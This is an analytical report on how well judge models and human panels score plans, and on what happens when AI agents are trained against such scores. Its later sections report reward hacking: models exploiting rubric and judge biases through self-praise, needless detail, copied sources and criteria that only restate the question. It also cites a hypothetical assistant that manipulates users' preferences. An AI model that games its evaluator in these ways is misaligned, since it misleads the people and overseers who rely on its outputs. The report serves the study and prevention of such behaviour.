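| r | Pairwise accuracy | Noise variance ÷ signal variance | Gain from picking the top-scored of 10 plans |
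|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 99 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 24 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 10 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1 | 1.08 |

The gains in the last column are in standard deviations of the plans' true value, compared with picking a plan at random.

A noise ratio of 99 and an accuracy of 53% describe the same evaluator. The ratio sounds far worse because it compares variances, which are squared. The typical size of the noise is about ten times that of the real differences between plans. If r is 0.2, it is about five times, and the worse of two plans gets the higher score 44% of the time.

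Some of this apparent noise comes from the results rather than the scores. The formula assumes that r is the correlation between the scores and the plans' true values, but studies can only compare scores with measured results, which depend partly on luck. If testing every idea in the study by Bansal and colleagues a second time would have produced results that correlated at 0.9 with the first, Claude Opus 5.5's correlation with the ideas' true effects would be 0.70 ÷ √0.9, or 0.74. For citations or start-up revenue, the correction could be much larger.

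### Why the winner's score is too high

A plan with a very high score is usually good, but its true value is usually less exceptional than its score. If r is the correlation between score and true value, plans that score z standard deviations above the mean have true values that average only rz standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose the true values of a group of plans average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the evaluator's scores correlate with them at r = 0.5. The noise then has three times the variance of the true values, so the scores have a standard deviation of 20. A plan that scores 90 is two standard deviations above the average score, but its expected true value is only one standard deviation above average, or 60 points. The other 30 points of its score are expected to be noise.

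When someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if the estimates for every option are right on average. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens because an option is more likely to come top when its value has been overestimated.

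In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, a person chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero, using estimates with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person should expect to be disappointed by that much. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than the article first reported, because its simulation contained an error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. When the true values are one unit apart, the person picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the original 0.22. At two units apart, the person picks the best option 92% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.21 on average.

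The remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average before acting on it. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods for this and describe them as "disciplined skepticism". A hierarchical Bayesian analysis first estimates the average and spread of the whole group, then uses them to set how far each score moves towards the average. In the example above, an evaluator would keep a quarter (r²) of each score's distance from the average, so a score of 90 would become 60.

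This adjustment doesn't change the order of the plans if all the scores are equally noisy, but it can if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a more accurate panel, with an r of 0.7, gives another plan a score of 80. Keeping 49% of that score's distance from the average gives an expected value of about 65 points, compared with 60 for the first plan. The second plan is therefore the better choice, even though its raw score is lower.

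Some evaluators already make part of this adjustment. If Opus 5.5's predictions in the study by Bansal and colleagues had been true effects plus noise, each predicted point of change would have corresponded to about 0.49 actual points, the r² of its predictions. The actual figure was 0.80, so the model had apparently already moderated most of its extreme predictions. A judge model's score out of ten includes no estimate of its reliability, so the developer has to work out the adjustment from past results.

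All these figures assume that plan values and evaluator errors follow bell curves. A very high score may deserve more trust than rz implies if a few plans are worth a hundred times as much as the rest, as in venture investing, and deserves less if the evaluator occasionally makes enormous mistakes.

### What choosing by score gains

The highest score among ten plans is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If r is the correlation between a plan's score and its true value, picking the highest-scoring plan gains an average of 1.54r standard deviations of true value. When r is 0.2, the gain is 0.31 standard deviations, which puts the chosen plan above about 62% of plans. When r is 0.7, the gain is 1.08, which puts it above about 86%.

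More candidates help, but with diminishing returns. With ten times as many plans, the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so an evaluator with an r of 0.2 would choose a plan whose result averages 0.50 standard deviations above the mean. Running two random plans and keeping the better one would gain slightly more, 0.56, if the results were accurate. Reading 100 plans may still take fewer resources than running a second one, but running plans can clearly teach us much more about them than a weak evaluator can.

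A strong evaluator can replace several experiments. Using an evaluator with an r of 0.7 to pick one plan out of ten gains 1.08, slightly more than running four randomly chosen plans and keeping the best (1.03). Running one plan instead of four would save almost 200 GPU-hours, at the average of 65 GPU-hours per experiment in the work by Wang and colleagues.

### What averaging several evaluators buys

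Averaging removes only the noise that evaluators don't share. Suppose each of k evaluators has the same validity r, and any two of their scores have a correlation of c. The average is just as closely tied to the plan's value as one score is, but its variance is only (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of the variance of one score. Dividing r by the square root of that fraction gives the validity of the average:

r√(k/(1 + (k − 1)c))

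As k grows, this approaches r/√c but never exceeds it. The table shows the validity of the average when each evaluator has an r of 0.2.

| Correlation between evaluators (c) | 2 evaluators | 3 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

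Grant reviewers are close to the case in the second row. With five reviewers, the correlation would be 0.30, and adding more could not raise it above 0.37. At 0.30, the noise still has ten times the variance of the signal.

The figures for NIH are probably lower, because 0.21, the estimate for all applicants, is already the validity of a panel's combined score. If that score is about as accurate as the average of three reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.34, a single reviewer has a validity of about 0.16, and the average of an unlimited number of reviewers would reach only 0.27. Adding reviewers would make funding decisions more consistent, but it would not make the scores much better at predicting citations.

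In the key-pressing experiment, averaging the academics' judgments doubled their validity, from 0.42 to 0.84. The academics agreed with each other about as little as grant reviewers do, but each knew much more about the answer than a grant reviewer does.

### Why copies of one judge model help less

If the same judge model scores a plan five times, the five scores will share most of their errors. Averaging them removes only the error that comes from random sampling when the model writes its answer. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's own biases, such as a preference for long plans, and can be reduced only by adding models with different biases. The rest comes from misconceptions that nearly all models share, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and adding more models doesn't remove it.

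Repeated runs help most when the model is inconsistent, and they don't help at all when it gives the same answer every time. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the agreement between Claude Sonnet 4's repeated plan ratings, c, was 0.63. At that level, unlimited repeats would raise an r of 0.2 to about 0.25. With more detailed instructions, c was 0.81, and unlimited repeats would raise the same r to only about 0.22.

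Different models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judge models choose the better of two chatbot responses and measured how often the models made mistakes on the same pairs. This error correlation, e, differs from c, which also rises when evaluators agree because they are right. Using k judges reduces the noise as much as using k/(1 + (k − 1)e) independent judges would.

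| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, from five open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Comparing chatbot responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Comparing chatbot responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9, from seven model families (Kohli) | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |

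The last row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With errors this correlated, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. On one of the three datasets, the panel's vote was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 84.2% of the time.

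Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between different Gemini models. They also tested two judges trained from the same base model in the same way, except for the random seed. These two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

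Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about a pair, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among the open models. But the three leading models were correct about 92% of the time, so a few wrong labels could account for a large share of their errors. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous.

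Neither study tested judges of plans, but the small gain from majority voting in the study by Foster and colleagues points the same way. On the common scale, it is the improvement we would expect from about 1.3 independent judges. (A majority vote wastes some information that an average of scores would keep, so the true number may be a little higher.)

Suppose three judge models each have a validity of 0.5. Averaging their scores would raise the validity to 0.71 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.57 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

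Adding weaker judges can bring in independent information without improving the decision. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting together. The averaging formula assumes that all judges are equally good, and an equal vote gives weak judges as much influence as strong ones.

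### Estimates for three kinds of plan

The ranges in this table are estimates based on the evidence above, and no study has measured them directly. They apply to one capable judge model or a small panel, given only the plan.

| Kind of plan | Estimated r | Pairwise accuracy | Noise variance ÷ signal variance | Gain from the top-scored of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, open-ended proposals | 0.05–0.25 | 52–58% | 15–400 | 0.1–0.4 |
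| Specific proposals in a well-studied field | 0.3–0.6 | 60–70% | 2–10 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Proposals scored by a model trained on similar past outcomes | 0.4–0.75 | 63–77% | 1–5 | 0.6–1.2 |

The main evidence for open-ended proposals is the estimated correlation, which is about 0.2 for grants, 0 to 0.18 for business plans and start-up summaries, and near zero for research ideas. The middle of the range, 0.15, is below the grant figure because an AI agent's proposals come without an applicant's record. The figure would be higher if the pool included many hopeless proposals or if everyone could measure the result in the same way. It would be lower for a shortlist of good proposals or for projects that change direction once they begin. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the study by Si and colleagues with about 400 projects instead of 43, which would reduce the margin of error on the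 correlation from 0.3 to 0.1.

A specific proposal names the change, the data and the measure of success. The correlation was 0.35 for complete programs, about 0.5 for one agent's candidate programs, and 0.53 for experiments without past records. The highest correlation was 0.70, for Opus 5.5, but it might be about 0.57 if the deliberately bad ideas were excluded. Stronger models would raise these correlations, and showing the evaluator the exact code probably would too.

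The correlation would be lower among similar candidates. This matters for rewards because training like that of Goel and colleagues compares one model's plans for the same goal, while many of the studies in the table compare quite different projects. If an agent's plan scores vary only half as much as the scores in those studies, the formula for range restriction reduces a correlation of 0.45 to 0.24. The figure from Foster and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because their judge models compared one agent's candidates at a single step, although the comparisons excluded near-ties.

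Training on past outcomes gave a validity of 0.75 in two studies, but both figures should be lowered. The figure from Mule and colleagues falls to about 0.6 after allowing for the missing close pairs, and Wen and colleagues' system reached only 0.41 on unpublished ideas. Validity probably depends most on how closely the new proposals resemble the old ones. In unfamiliar fields, Mule's model chose correctly on only 46% of pairs under the strict rule about order, so its validity there could be anywhere from zero to moderate. A developer can check validity fairly easily by running a random sample of new proposals and comparing their results with the scores.

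The top of that range also assumes that nobody has trained the proposer to get high scores from the judge model. In the study by Lin and colleagues, such training roughly halved the fixed predictor's accuracy.

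## What happens when an AI is trained to raise its plan score?

Training on a plan-level reward raises the scores, but whether the plans get better depends on what kind of errors the evaluator makes. Random errors mostly slow the training down. Consistent errors, such as giving higher scores to confident wording, do more damage because the model learns to exploit them. When one team trained a model to write research plans, experts usually preferred the trained model's plans, but nobody carried out the plans.

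### One round of training

Goel and colleagues trained their model with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In each round, the model writes eight plans for one goal and the judge model scores them. The training program turns each score into an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations the score is above or below the group's average. The update makes plans with positive advantages more likely and plans with negative advantages less likely, and advantages further from zero have more effect.

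The four plans from the earlier example deserve scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, which would give the best plan an advantage of +1.7. If the judge model wrongly marks three criteria as unmet for the best plan and three as met for the weakest, the scores become 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The weakest plan then has an advantage of +1.7, and the update makes the model being trained more likely to write plans like it.

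Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small errors when the plans are nearly equal. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 give the top plan the same +1.7, so one wrongly credited criterion can change the model as much as a real lead of three criteria.

### Random errors cost time

Scoring errors that follow no pattern cancel out over many groups of plans, but they slow training. If r is the correlation between scores and true values among plans for the same goal, the average update still points in the right direction but is only r times as strong as it would be with perfect scores. The random part of each update stays about the same size. Averaging over n times as many plans shrinks this part by a factor of √n, so training needs about 1/r² times as many plans to make equally reliable progress.

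An r of 0.5 therefore requires four times as many plans, and an r of 0.2 requires 25 times as many. Specific proposals, with an estimated r of 0.3 to 0.6, require 3 to 11 times as many, and vague ones, with an estimated r of 0.05 to 0.25, require 16 to 400 times as many. Scoring 25 plans may still take far less computing time than running one experiment, so random error alone does not rule out plan-level rewards.

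The judge model's errors count as random here if they share no pattern that the AI being trained can carry over from one goal to the next. The judge may still repeat such an error every time it sees the same plan. But if training returns to the same goals many times, the AI may also learn mistakes specific to those goals.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for tasks with right and wrong answers. In their analysis, whether the model improves or gets worse depends on the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If a grader accepts 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the difference is 0.3, and the model should eventually become as accurate as it would with a perfect grader. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They tested this by corrupting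 the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling when the difference fell below zero.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) is less optimistic, and proves that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse final model. The results may differ because many developers penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the basic analysis in *Rate or Fate?* leaves out this penalty. With the penalty, training settles where it balances the reward, which happens sooner when the reward is weaker.

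### How much random error has training tolerated?

In a coding experiment, training still worked well when 30% of the comparisons were backwards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. They reversed every test result in a random share p of the groups of programs, so that the worst program in each of those groups got the best score. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

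Reversing a group's results turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, so 1 − 2p plays the same role as r.

| Groups reversed | Equivalent r | Plans needed (1/r²) | Average share of tests passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 89.0% |
| 5–20% | 0.9–0.6 | 1.2–2.8 | Within 1 point of this |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 1.4 points lower |
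| 30% | 0.4 | 6 | 2.0 points lower |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | Much lower |

The model had scored 48.7% before training, so reversing 30% of the groups removed only about a twentieth of the improvement. These figures are uncertain. With 20% of the groups reversed, for example, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

On this scale, judging specific proposals is like reversing 20–35% of the groups, and judging vague ones is like reversing 38–48%. The comparison probably makes plan-level rewards look better than they are, because a judge model makes separate mistakes about individual plans. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the individual test results at random, the final score was 85.2%, compared with 88.3% when they reversed 10% of whole groups. Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with programming, because the model lost points for failing to present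 its program as a code block and the researchers left that penalty uncorrupted.

They also tried graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 54% to 60% both with correct rewards and with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. But they ran each version only once.

Wrong reference answers did more harm in a study of mathematics. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on math problems and varied how many of the reference answers were wrong. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 1.5% lower when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8% lower when all of them were. They found no safe level of error, although a loss as small as 1.5% could be partly due to chance.

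Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang later checked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the gap on the same benchmark grew to 9%, and the model trained on the remaining wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

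The two studies' results probably differ because the errors stayed the same in only one of them. Plesner's team drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could cancel out. In the mathematics study, a problem kept the same wrong answer throughout, taken from an earlier attempt by the same base model. The rewards therefore reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make. On average, it earned 149% more reward during training than it did with the correct answers.

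Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

A program can check the answers to all these tasks. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on research plans, which would require knowing how good the plans really were.

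### Consistent errors get learned

A judge model's bias toward a particular phrase does not cancel out, because it raises the scores of answers containing that phrase in every group. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They added a bias on purpose to test its effect. A small model answered health questions or followed detailed instructions, and received a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words.

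The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It learned to use features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones sooner than features found mainly in bad answers. If plans follow the same pattern, a model may quickly learn to add technical detail, which often accompanies good work.

Training with an added bias could leave the model worse than it was before training. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

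Testing a judge model before training can easily miss such a bias. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and one plan in 100 contains a phrase that adds an undeserved 0.5 to its score. This would lower the judge's validity only slightly, from 0.50 to about 0.47. But the phrase raises a plan's score by more than three standard deviations, so training will quickly make it common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in 2022 by training a model on a weaker reward model and checking it with a stronger "gold" one. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports their finding that past a certain point, further training lowers the gold score. The training score keeps climbing while the gold score rises, levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and plotting the two scores together has become the standard way to look for it.

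Plesner and colleagues saw the same pattern when judge models predicted whether programs would pass their tests, without running them. Such predictions are similar to a plan-level reward, but they can be checked against real results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the share of tests passed peaked at 70% early in training and then fell to 65%, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the share reached 87%, compared with 90% when the reward came from running the tests. Each judge had only one training run. The fixed predictor in Lin and colleagues' study suggests that idea evaluators have the same weakness.

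### A better judge with an incomplete list

A stronger judge model makes fewer mistakes about whether a plan meets the criteria, but it can't correct for what the criteria leave out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model on rubric rewards for medical and science questions, and had three leading models from different companies check the answers.

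With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, many of the apparent gains were false. Early in the medical training, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, they rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. GPT-4o-mini's errors often involved a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one.

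Even the model trained with the better judge gave medical answers that were rated worse overall than the original model's. The three checkers preferred its answers on 86% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

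The criteria probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer or research plan should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

### Training a model to write research plans

Goel and colleagues collected 6,872 machine-learning research goals for training, each from a different conference paper. A plan met a criterion only if the judge model found that the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and no more complex than necessary. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could use at most 750 words per plan.

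The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 new goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| More likely to lead to good results if carried out | 73.4% |
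| Sounder | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The overall 70% preference for the trained model is far too strong to be due to chance, although the improvement was moderate, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model on 31 goals and the original on two. This split is consistent with the 70% preference, since three experts deciding independently, each with a 70% chance of choosing the trained model, would produce a split of about 34 to 3.

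The experts expected better results from plans that they found less feasible and less clear. Such expectations have been wrong before. In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI's ideas lost their lead once researchers tried them. Nobody carried out the plans in Goel's study, so it shows that training made the plans more convincing to experts, but not whether they would work better.

The experts also saw plans from step 100, before the clearest signs of over-optimisation. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, yet the training judge rated them as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less so. Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to decide when to stop training, which was sensible given how long each expert comparison took.

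But Claude was a doubtful substitute for the experts, because its overall preferences matched their majority view on only 50% of goals (Cohen's kappa 0.08). The divergence at step 120 is good evidence that two judge models had begun to disagree, but it doesn't show when experts would have stopped seeing an improvement.

A jury of three models did better, matching the experts on 69% of goals with a kappa of 0.30. But assuming there were no ties, the experts' majority favoured the trained model on about 80% of goals, so always choosing it would have matched them more often than the jury did. The jury's verdicts are still informative about averages over many plans, as Goel and colleagues argue, but GRPO depends on comparing a handful of plans for one goal.

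Training on medical papers also raised the model's scores on machine-learning goals, by 15%. This may reflect a general ability to plan research, or judge models in every field may reward the same writing habits. It is hard to tell which without results from executed plans.

### Criteria that repeat the question

A plan can also score well by restating its instructions. If the goal says that the method must be fully automated and a criterion checks for this, the model can earn credit just by saying that its method is fully automated. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model how many criteria in several datasets it could infer from the question alone. In the research-plan datasets, the share was 31% for machine learning and 34% for a broader set of preprints.

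Some of this overlap is deliberate, since a plan should respect the constraints it was given. Under the general guidelines, the judge model also should not accept a bare claim that the plan handles something. But about three of the ten criteria for each goal test reading more than research skill.

*PaperGym* reduces the overlap by taking the question from each paper's aim and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A language model proposes some criteria from the question and others from the reference answer, then keeps the ten most important. This lowered the overlap to 3.7%, although the model that measured it had also written the criteria.

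In a three-way comparison on the machine-learning goals from Goel and colleagues, a judge model picked the plan from a small model trained on this data 58% of the time, the plan from the same model trained on another set of science criteria 28% of the time, and the untrained model's plan 14% of the time. Training on the new data seems to add more of what judge models score highly, but again nobody ran the plans.

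Most research problems have several reasonable solutions, so a reasonable plan may fail criteria taken from the paper's own method if it uses a different approach. Removing the easy criteria could therefore give more weight to guessing the paper's method.

### Making the score harder to exploit

Other researchers have changed how plans are scored against the criteria during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when scores on separate criteria are added up, a model can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give a plan credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. For example, if having a detailed budget and having a control group were put in the same group, a plan to test a drug without a control group would get no credit for its budget.

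*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the simpler idea of leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains twice on exactly the same list. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge model from a different family also scores the answers. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a sign of over-optimisation.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the criteria during training. It trains a model to answer research questions with cited sources. At each step, another language model compares several answers and proposes new criteria, including penalties for tricks it detects. For example, if the model starts copying its sources word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise copying. The system also drops criteria that every answer meets or every answer fails, because they don't help to compare the answers. New criteria can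 stop a trick that the criteria-writing model recognises, but if that model itself favours needless technical detail, it is unlikely to write a penalty for it.

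## Should an agent be rewarded for its plan or for its results?

It is usually better to reward results when they arrive quickly, when the agent can repeat the task often enough for luck to average out, and when it can't easily get a good result by unacceptable means. Rewarding the plan makes more sense when results take years or a failure would do lasting harm, provided the evaluator can tell good plans from bad ones. The choice is hardest when results are slow or dangerous and the evaluator can't judge plans well, as is often the case in open-ended research.

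### What each reward misses

A result can expose a mistake that no reader of the plan noticed, such as the nonexistent dataset in one of the AI-written proposals that Si and colleagues tested.

But a single result also depends on luck. Suppose one plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and an agent tries each once. The better plan succeeds while the other fails 30% of the time, the reverse happens 20% of the time, and they tie in the other 50%. Counting ties as half, comparing one result from each plan identifies the better plan 55% of the time, which is no more accurate than a weak judge of plans. With about 200 attempts at each plan, the better one would come out ahead roughly 98% of the time.

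People find this luck hard to ignore. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate the thinking behind decisions, such as a surgeon's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, yet they rated the decision as better if the patient survived. The students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said they should not. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people and found that ratings were 0.77 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after a success is higher than about 78% of the ratings after a failure.

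Rewarding an agent for one result introduces the same error into its training. The error averages out over thousands of attempts at similar tasks, but not over a few expensive attempts.

An agent can also get a good result in a way nobody wanted. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns from its users' total satisfaction and could raise that total by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action separately, an action would not earn extra reward by changing their preferences later.

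Rewarding an agent for its plan gives it feedback within minutes, and an evaluator can stop a dangerous plan before the agent acts on it. The main weakness is that the reward depends on how good the plan looks to the evaluator, so training teaches the agent to write plans that look good, whether or not they would work.

### Steps and answers in mathematics

The two kinds of reward have been compared longest in mathematics, where developers can reward a model for each step of a solution or only for the final answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. One version learned only from its own attempts that reached the right answer, while another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

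The model made 96 attempts at each problem. The researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to predict whether an answer or step is correct. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose an attempt | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
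| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on full solutions, and needed only a number for each problem instead of a paragraph. But more of those right answers came from bad reasoning. In one solution, the model claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

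The figures in the last column are rough because the checkers sometimes disagreed, even about primary-school reasoning. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

The reward model trained only on final answers judged steps fairly well. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics. Bad mathematical reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well improve the user's rating.

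*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, up to the first mistake in each. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Given many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

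The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Step labels again gave better results, probably because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere. A reward model therefore learns little from a label that marks an attempt as failed, and much more from one that shows which line is wrong. Uesato and colleagues may have seen so little difference in final answers because their step-trained reward model had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from.

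Neither study closely resembles judging plans. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer, and those who did so for Uesato and colleagues could see a complete reference solution. An evaluator of an untested plan has neither. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward model only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that produced them, so their study doesn't show how reliable step scores remain when a model is trained to earn high ones.

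By 2025, leading developers had largely returned to rewarding final answers in mathematics and coding. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released that January, mainly on whether final answers were right. Its researchers had tried rewarding individual steps but stopped, partly because they found step rewards too easy to exploit. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answer rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Step rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from step scores in mathematics, but only when the final answer is used to constrain them, because the scores alone can favour fluent solutions that are wrong.

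### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

A step in a proof is right or wrong whatever happens next. One solution in Lightman's data goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14, and a reader can check this step from the two lines alone. If every step of a proof is correct, so is the conclusion.

The value of a step in a plan depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Testing a drug at 50 mg first may be a sensible decision and still fail. Checking the plan more carefully will reduce the evaluator's mistakes, but it won't reveal how patients respond to 50 mg. A score for this step is therefore a forecast, and a plan made entirely of reasonable steps can have a low chance of success.

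Step rewards for agents are hard to separate from results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate whether an agent's action was right from what eventually happened. A reward model trained on such estimates can score an action before its result arrives, but it has learned from earlier results, so it may reward the same unwanted shortcuts as a reward based directly on results.

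*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) scores steps in primary-school mathematics by comparing them with a reference solution. Scoring an agent's plans this way would penalise good plans that take a different approach from the reference.

A program can check some parts of a plan, much as it can check the steps of a proof. It can test whether a dataset exists, whether a tool accepts the planned input and whether the total cost is under budget. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses roughly this kind of check, testing each operation against its declared inputs and outputs. These checks are hard to fool and don't need a judge model, but they can't determine whether the idea will work.

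### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use forecasts deliberately and keep later results out of the reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action earns only its own immediate reward. The approval is far-sighted because an overseer adds a forecast of how useful the action will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

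ordinary reward for a step = immediate reward + rewards from all later steps

MONA reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the step's later value

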